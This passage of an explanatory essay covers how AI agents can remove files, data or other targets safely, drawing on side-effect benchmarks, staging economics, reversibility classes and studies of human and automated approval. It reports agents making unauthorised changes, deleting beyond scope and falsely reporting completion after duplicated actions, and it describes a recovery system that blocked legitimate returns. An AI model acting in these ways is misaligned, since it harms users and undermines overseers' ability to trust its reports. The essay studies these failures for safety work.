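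Designers can instead exempt the target from the penalty and keep a high weight on everything else. The agent could then remove the target when it predicted no other harm, and stop when it predicted some. Where people know what must survive, they can also set a fixed limit, such as the minimum habitat for rails in the cordgrass model. Neither approach protects a dependency that both the agent and its designers have missed.

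### Applying these ideas to language-model agents

A real computer has too many possible states to compare. OpenAI's training on conflicting edits avoids comparing states by rewarding a model for leaving one kind of thing alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the general form of attainable utility but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from evaluators, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing.

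Their system also raises *β* after a harmful outcome and lowers it slightly after a harmless one. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of harmful outcomes stayed close to the limit the researchers set. Adjusting *β* this way requires someone to notice the harm soon after the action. If an agent deleted the tax folder in August and the report failed five months later, the system would already have counted the deletion as harmless and lowered *β*, making the agent a little less cautious.

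#### Changes that the user did not authorise

In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured side effects but did not try to reduce them. They wrote 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified which changes each request authorised. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series counts as a side effect. Eleven models each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total.

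The agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the user's goal. The second figure overstates how often an agent finished a clear task and did something extra, because it includes 45 tasks in which the request was deliberately ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. These tasks had no goal to fail, so every run counted as successful. Among successful runs on the other 156 tasks, 4.1% included an unauthorised change.

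Huang and colleagues also report that unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the target was linked to other items. The last column below shows the rate for clear requests alone, calculated from their breakdown.

| What the target was linked to | All requests | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing obvious | 9.4% | 10.6% | About 9% |
| People outside the organisation | 11.0% | 16.7% | About 9% |
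| A series, email thread or related ticket | 22.1% | 76.1% | About 9% |
| Related items in other tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | About 7% |

When the request was clear, links to other items did not raise the rate. The whole increase came from ambiguous requests, where agents often picked one of several similar items instead of asking. Telling agents to confirm changes reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also reduced the share of goals they met by 13 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark does not simulate a full conversation, so the agents might have finished some of those tasks if a real user had answered them.

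This benchmark measures only whether the agent had permission, so if a user explicitly asked an agent to delete the tax folder, the deletion would count as a complete success.

#### Side effects that the agent cannot see

Some side effects happen because the agent can't tell whether its last action worked. Suppose an agent asks a service to delete the oldest backup and gets no reply. If the first request went through, repeating it deletes the next-oldest backup.

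In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested similar situations in 25,930 runs with simulated payments, emails, posts and other services. When an agent could check whether its request had worked, leading models told to do everything exactly once repeated an action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and the models repeated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

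A penalty for duplicates would not give the agent the missing information. Changing the services helped much more. When Li let every request carry an *idempotency key*, a label that allows a service to recognise and ignore a repeated request, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report would rarely have alerted the user.

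#### Reminders at the point of action

Agents can also overlook a consequence they are able to work out. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), agents play a game where they can read records and then travel back in time to change an event. Whatever they have read becomes fixed, so reading the wrong record can make the change they need impossible. InfraBench contained a realistic version of this problem, where opening a damaged database could destroy information needed to repair it.

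Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of games, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%. Adding a sentence to the rules saying that reading can make some changes impossible prevented between a third and a half of these mistakes. Attaching the same warning to every record cut the rates to 1%, 6% and 3%. The warning did not identify the harmful record, so the models could work out which one it was once prompted to consider it.

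Zhang suggests that warnings might work better in the description of each tool than in an agent's general instructions. The description of a delete command, for example, could include a reminder that other programs may need the file. Zhang did not test this, and cites another benchmark in which notes about a tool's effects made no measurable difference.

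## When a removal should be reversible, staged or approved by a person

A penalty or a reminder helps only if the agent can work out what a removal might break. Otherwise, the agent can still remove the target in a way that leaves time to discover any damage and undo it. Waiting and keeping copies cost money, so the agent has to decide when they are worth it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

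In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separately studied decisions that can't be undone, such as building on a wilderness. People who wait can still build later, so if they are likely to learn more about the land's value, waiting is worth something even if they don't mind taking risks. Economists call the value of waiting *option value*. Henry showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

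Suppose a company could save $1,800 by deleting a database that looks unused. There is a 2% chance that something depends on it, and losing it for good would then cost $500,000. Deleting it immediately would cost $10,000 on average (2% of $500,000), more than the $1,800 it would save, so a company that had to decide today should keep it. But the company could switch the database off, keep a copy, and delete the copy later if nothing fails.

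### A rule for staging

Whether this is better than immediate deletion depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the target has a hidden dependency.
- *L* is the loss if the dependency surfaces after permanent removal.
- *r* is the cost if it surfaces while someone can still restore the target, including the savings lost by restoring it.
- *q* is the chance that an existing dependency surfaces during that period.
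- *c* is the cost of staging, such as storage and staff time.

If every dependency surfaces eventually, immediate removal has an expected cost of *pL*. Staging costs *c*, plus *r* if a dependency surfaces in time and *L* if it surfaces too late. Staging is therefore cheaper when:

*c* + *pqr* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L* < *pL*

*c* < *pq*(*L* − *r*)

In the example, let *r* be $2,000 ($1,800 in lost savings plus $200 of work), *q* be 0.9 and *c* be $500. The right side is then 0.02 × 0.9 × $498,000 = $8,964, almost 18 times the cost of staging.

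| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Keep the database | $0 |
| Delete it immediately | −$8,200 |
| Switch it off, wait, then delete it | +$264 |

The rule compares two ways of removing something, so the company also has to compare staged removal with keeping the database. Here staged removal is better by only $264, mainly because one dependency in ten is still discovered too late.

Usage logs give only a rough idea of *p*, but the company can calculate the break-even value, which is $500 ÷ (0.9 × $498,000), or about 0.11%. It should stage the deletion unless it is confident that fewer than about one such database in 900 has a hidden dependency.

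The company can use the same calculation to decide how long to wait. If the dependency is a job that runs once a year on an unknown date, each extra day of waiting during the first year raises *q* by 1/365, which is worth 0.02 × $498,000 ÷ 365, or about $27. Storing a 60-gigabyte copy typically costs a few dollars a month, so the company should keep the copy for at least a year.

These are averages, which suit a company that makes many deletions. If a single loss would bankrupt the company, it should stage the deletion even when the rule narrowly favors not staging it.

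A dependency "surfaces" only when someone notices the failure and traces it to the removal. The zeros in the tax report could easily have gone unnoticed. A disabled target should produce an error that stops the program and names a person to contact.

### When staging fails

Staging is useless if the harm takes longer to appear than the remover waits. In that case *q* is zero, so the right side of the rule is zero however large the loss. This would happen with the tax folder if the remover waited 60 days from August. A one-year trial of China's sparrow campaign could have missed the harm for the same reason.

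#### Targets that grow back

Staging also works badly when the target can recover between stages. Suppose an island has 10,000 rats, about as many as it can feed, and a small population triples every season. If a team kills 99% of them, the 100 survivors become 8,100 after four seasons. If it kills 99.9%, the ten survivors become about 7,300 after six. Leaving a tenth as many survivors delays the recovery by only about two seasons.

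A rodent eradication has to reach every animal that could breed. Clearing one part of an island at a time doesn't help unless something stops rats from returning. On Macquarie Island, the team had to start again after the weather cut short its first baiting season.

That first season was still a useful trial because it showed the team how dangerous the poison was to other wildlife before they baited everywhere. A trial in a small area can reveal side effects even if the full removal has to happen all at once.

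Slower removal may still be right for a target that grows back, as with San Francisco Bay's cordgrass, but regrowth between stages adds work. In software, a scheduled job that keeps recreating deleted files can undo a cleanup in a similar way.

#### Targets that do harm while they remain

Malware may steal more data or spread to other machines every day it stays on a computer, so *c* has to include that harm. If the harm costs the company $1,000 a day, leaving the malware in place for nine days costs more than the $8,964 that staging was worth in the example. Cleaning one machine at a time may also warn the intruder or let the malware spread back to machines already cleaned.

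A removal can be both quick and reversible. Antivirus programs often *quarantine* a suspicious file by moving it to a place where it can't run. This stops any harm immediately, and the user can restore the file if it turns out to be harmless. But when someone has asked a company to erase their personal data, keeping a copy may itself be harmful.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the removal partway through. Nobody could do that with the tamarisk beetles once they had spread.

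### Ways to stage a removal

The YoloFS file system provides a form of soft deletion by holding back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. On 112 routine file tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Code needed the user to step in 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often in both cases.

Other programs can still see a deleted file until the user accepts the deletion. This protects well against deleting the wrong file, but it doesn't reveal what depends on a file the user meant to delete. A tax program that depends on a deleted folder, for example, would find it as usual and fail only after the user had made the deletion permanent. To expose a hidden dependency, the remover has to make the file or folder unavailable to all users and programs while keeping it restorable.

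In a *scream test*, engineers switch something off and wait to see who complains before removing it. Meta's SCARF runs one before it deletes data. The test needs a quick way to switch the target back on, and it is unsuitable for anything whose sudden absence could injure someone.

Brief planned outages, which Google uses before shutting down old systems, limit the disruption further. An outage reveals only the programs that try to use the target during that time, so its timing can matter more than its length. A one-hour outage while the January report was running would have revealed the tax program's dependency.

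A company can also start by removing something for a small share of users. In January 2024, Google blocked third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, for 1% of users of its Chrome browser. It planned to block them for everyone but dropped the plan that July. Starting small limits the harm but can miss rare dependencies. If ten customers in a million rely on a feature, a random 1% sample has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of including none of them.

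All these methods need a copy that survives the removal. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, but an agent with full access to his AWS account might still be able to delete them. Amazon's storage service has a setting called Object Lock, which in its strongest mode stops everyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a copy before a chosen date. The storage system enforces this, so it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

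### Sorting actions by how reversible they are

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes that a system can use to decide whether an agent may act alone.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | A full record, the power to restore it without help, and no outsider affected | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
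| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can undo or make up for it | Never act alone |

R1 has the three requirements that Waghmare and Sufi set for exact restoration. An action the system doesn't recognise counts as R4 unless a trusted description of the tool supports a lower class. A person can still authorise an R4 action.

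The class of a deletion depends on how it can be undone. Deleting the tax folder is R4 if no copy exists and R3 if only the company's IT staff can restore it. If the agent saves a copy and confirms that it can restore the folder from it, the deletion becomes R1 for as long as the copy lasts and nobody outside has felt the effects. If the copy fails, the original class applies again. At PocketOS, recovery depended on Railway's staff, so the deletion was at best R3.

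#### How consistently people can apply the classes

With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi assigned draft classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that agents can connect to. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0 and 115 (21%) in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft; 67 were higher and six were lower.

This doesn't mean that half the draft was wrong. The review was not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the draft and mostly approved ratings suggested by an AI. Some of the AI's suggestions also contained errors. Many disagreements were about assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change or who would carry out the recovery, so a label is much more useful if it comes with the conditions that make it true.

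In experiments, whether unsaved text could be recovered after closing a browser tab depended on the browser and the type of text field. Chromium and Firefox could restore text from a plain box, but Safari could not. None of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. No single class for "close a tab" would therefore have been right in every case.

#### Undoing someone else's work

The experiments also showed that undoing an action late can be dangerous. Besides the overwritten file edits, Waghmare and Sufi tested a database in which an agent created a table, another writer added a row to it, and the undo step then deleted both. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the two states would have passed.

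In a Git project, a contributor saved a change after the agent had saved its own. The usual undo command removed the contributor's change from the current history instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. In both tests, a simple check for later changes stopped the undo and preserved the newer work.

Undoing a creation means removing something, and other things may depend on it in ways that aren't obvious. The risk grows over time, because people have longer to build on the changed state. Someone restoring a folder after several months should put the old copy beside the current files and compare them before replacing anything.

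#### Do the classes save people time?

Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of their policy to records of 1,209 harmless runs. It would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. Saving copies beforehand would have eliminated only one of those requests, because few of the actions were changes to private files that the system could copy. YoloFS reduced interruptions, but its tasks were all file operations. The number of interruptions a reversible design prevents therefore depends on the agent's tasks.

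### Searching for a way back

Instead of giving each action a class, the system in *POLAR* looks for steps that would undo it. Specialists first write a catalogue of which tools reverse which others, and under what conditions. When an agent proposes a change, the system works backwards through the catalogue to build a recovery plan. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the plan gets the score of its weakest step:

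plan score = lowest step score

Suppose one recovery step restores a record and scores 0.99, and another refunds a payment minus a fee and scores 0.81. The plan gets the lowest score, 0.81, and passes the threshold of 0.80. If the change also has an outside effect that nobody can take back, the score drops to 0 and the system refuses the change. Using the lowest score makes sense because a good recovery step can't make up for an impossible one.

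The researchers tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the airline, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. At the shop, the score of one stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The system blocked that model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, even though a return can be what the customer asked for.

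The researchers also tested a version for the airline that could find no way to undo any change and so refused nearly all of them. Its score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. The full system's gain may therefore have come from stopping weak models from making changes at all, rather than from its search for ways to undo them. The scores also measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the system prevented.

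The catalogue might also correctly list a way to restore the tax folder without mentioning the January report, and someone would still have to notice the report's failure in time to restore the folder. When a removal can't be undone, an AI system has good reason to ask a person first, but it shouldn't refuse a removal the person wants just because it is irreversible.

### What people catch when they approve actions

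Asking a person for approval helps only if they read the request and can tell what the action would do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most commands are safe.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

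Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust in the agent.

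Asking the testers to check the commands that the automatic reviewer let through would have added little. The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of them, so adding their checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

#### Vague requests to clean up

The automatic reviewer is worse at judging how much the user authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a Git project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

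In tests, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The sample is small, but the problem especially matters for removal goals, which often name a result without listing everything the agent may delete. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

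#### What a reviewer can know

Even an attentive person may not have enough information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Grigorev understood the command he approved but did not know which objects it would delete.

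*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests show whether an action is recoverable. For the tax folder, a request might read: "Delete 60 gigabytes of tax data? It was last opened in January, no copy exists, and the accountants have not yet been asked." Someone who knew nothing about the January report would then have a reason to ask. The request should also go to the accountants, because a programmer's approval adds little if the programmer knows no more than the agent.

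Better wording won't help if there are too many approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people may not understand a permission request even when they see it, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings.

People may pay more attention to a single plan covering the whole removal than to a separate request for each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the figures don't show that they catch more dangerous actions when reviewing plans. But a plan can list every target and its dependencies in one place, and the agent should have to ask again if that list changes.

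### Official guidance

Government guidance generally recommends human involvement in irreversible actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, treats reversibility as one factor in how much damage an agent could do. It advises organisations to require approval at important points, including before an agent permanently deletes data, sends messages or makes payments.

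The framework includes an example from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Type of request | Share | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity and fully reversible, such as resetting a password | 60% | Act with the user's confirmation, with audits every two weeks |
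| Moderate severity and partly reversible, such as correcting a link between systems | 30% | Diagnose the problem and act only after an engineer approves |
| High severity and hard to reverse, such as changing security settings | 10% | Nothing |

This saves engineers' attention for the requests that need it. Dayos also considers severity separately, which matters because even a reversible mistake can cause harm before someone corrects it. The framework is an example of how a company can organise the work, but it includes no error rates to show how much safer the work becomes.

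The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), says organisations should start agents on lower-risk tasks and keep meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions, according to Mondaq's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

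This advice works only if someone recognises that an action is irreversible. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, so an instruction to ask before deleting production data might not have stopped it. IMDA recommends using rules that the system enforces rather than instructions that the model has to follow, especially for riskier actions. It also advises denying an action when nobody is available to approve it.

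IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean the reviewers approve everything. But a very reliable agent would also produce a low rate. A company could distinguish these cases by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that can't run, as in Anthropic's experiment, and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

### Choosing how to remove something

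The table below combines reversibility, evidence of use and the consequences of delay. A target is "restorable" if the agent or its user has a tested copy and can put it back without outside help. If nobody knows whether a target is restorable, the agent should treat the removal as irreversible.

The tax folder starts in the row for irreversible removals with uncertain use. Saving a tested copy moves it to the row for restorable targets with uncertain use. The agent can then delete the original in August to free disk space, as long as the copy is on another disk and stays there until after the January report.

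| Reversibility | Evidence of use | Cost of delay | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | None, and the checks cover rare uses | Low or high | Let the agent remove it, report the removal and keep the copy for a fixed period |
| Restorable | Uncertain | Low | Switch it off for everyone and keep the copy until after the next likely use |
| Restorable | Uncertain or in use | High | Isolate it immediately, keep a safe copy and warn likely users |
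| Compensable | Uncertain | Low | Ask the people who would bear the remaining loss, then start with a small share |
| Irreversible | Uncertain | Low | Make a copy if possible; otherwise ask likely users, wait, and require a person's approval |
| Restorable, compensable or irreversible | In use | Low | Provide a replacement and move the users to it before removing the target |
| Compensable or irreversible | Uncertain or in use | High | Have a person with authority weigh both harms; if the target can grow back, prepare to remove all of it in one operation |
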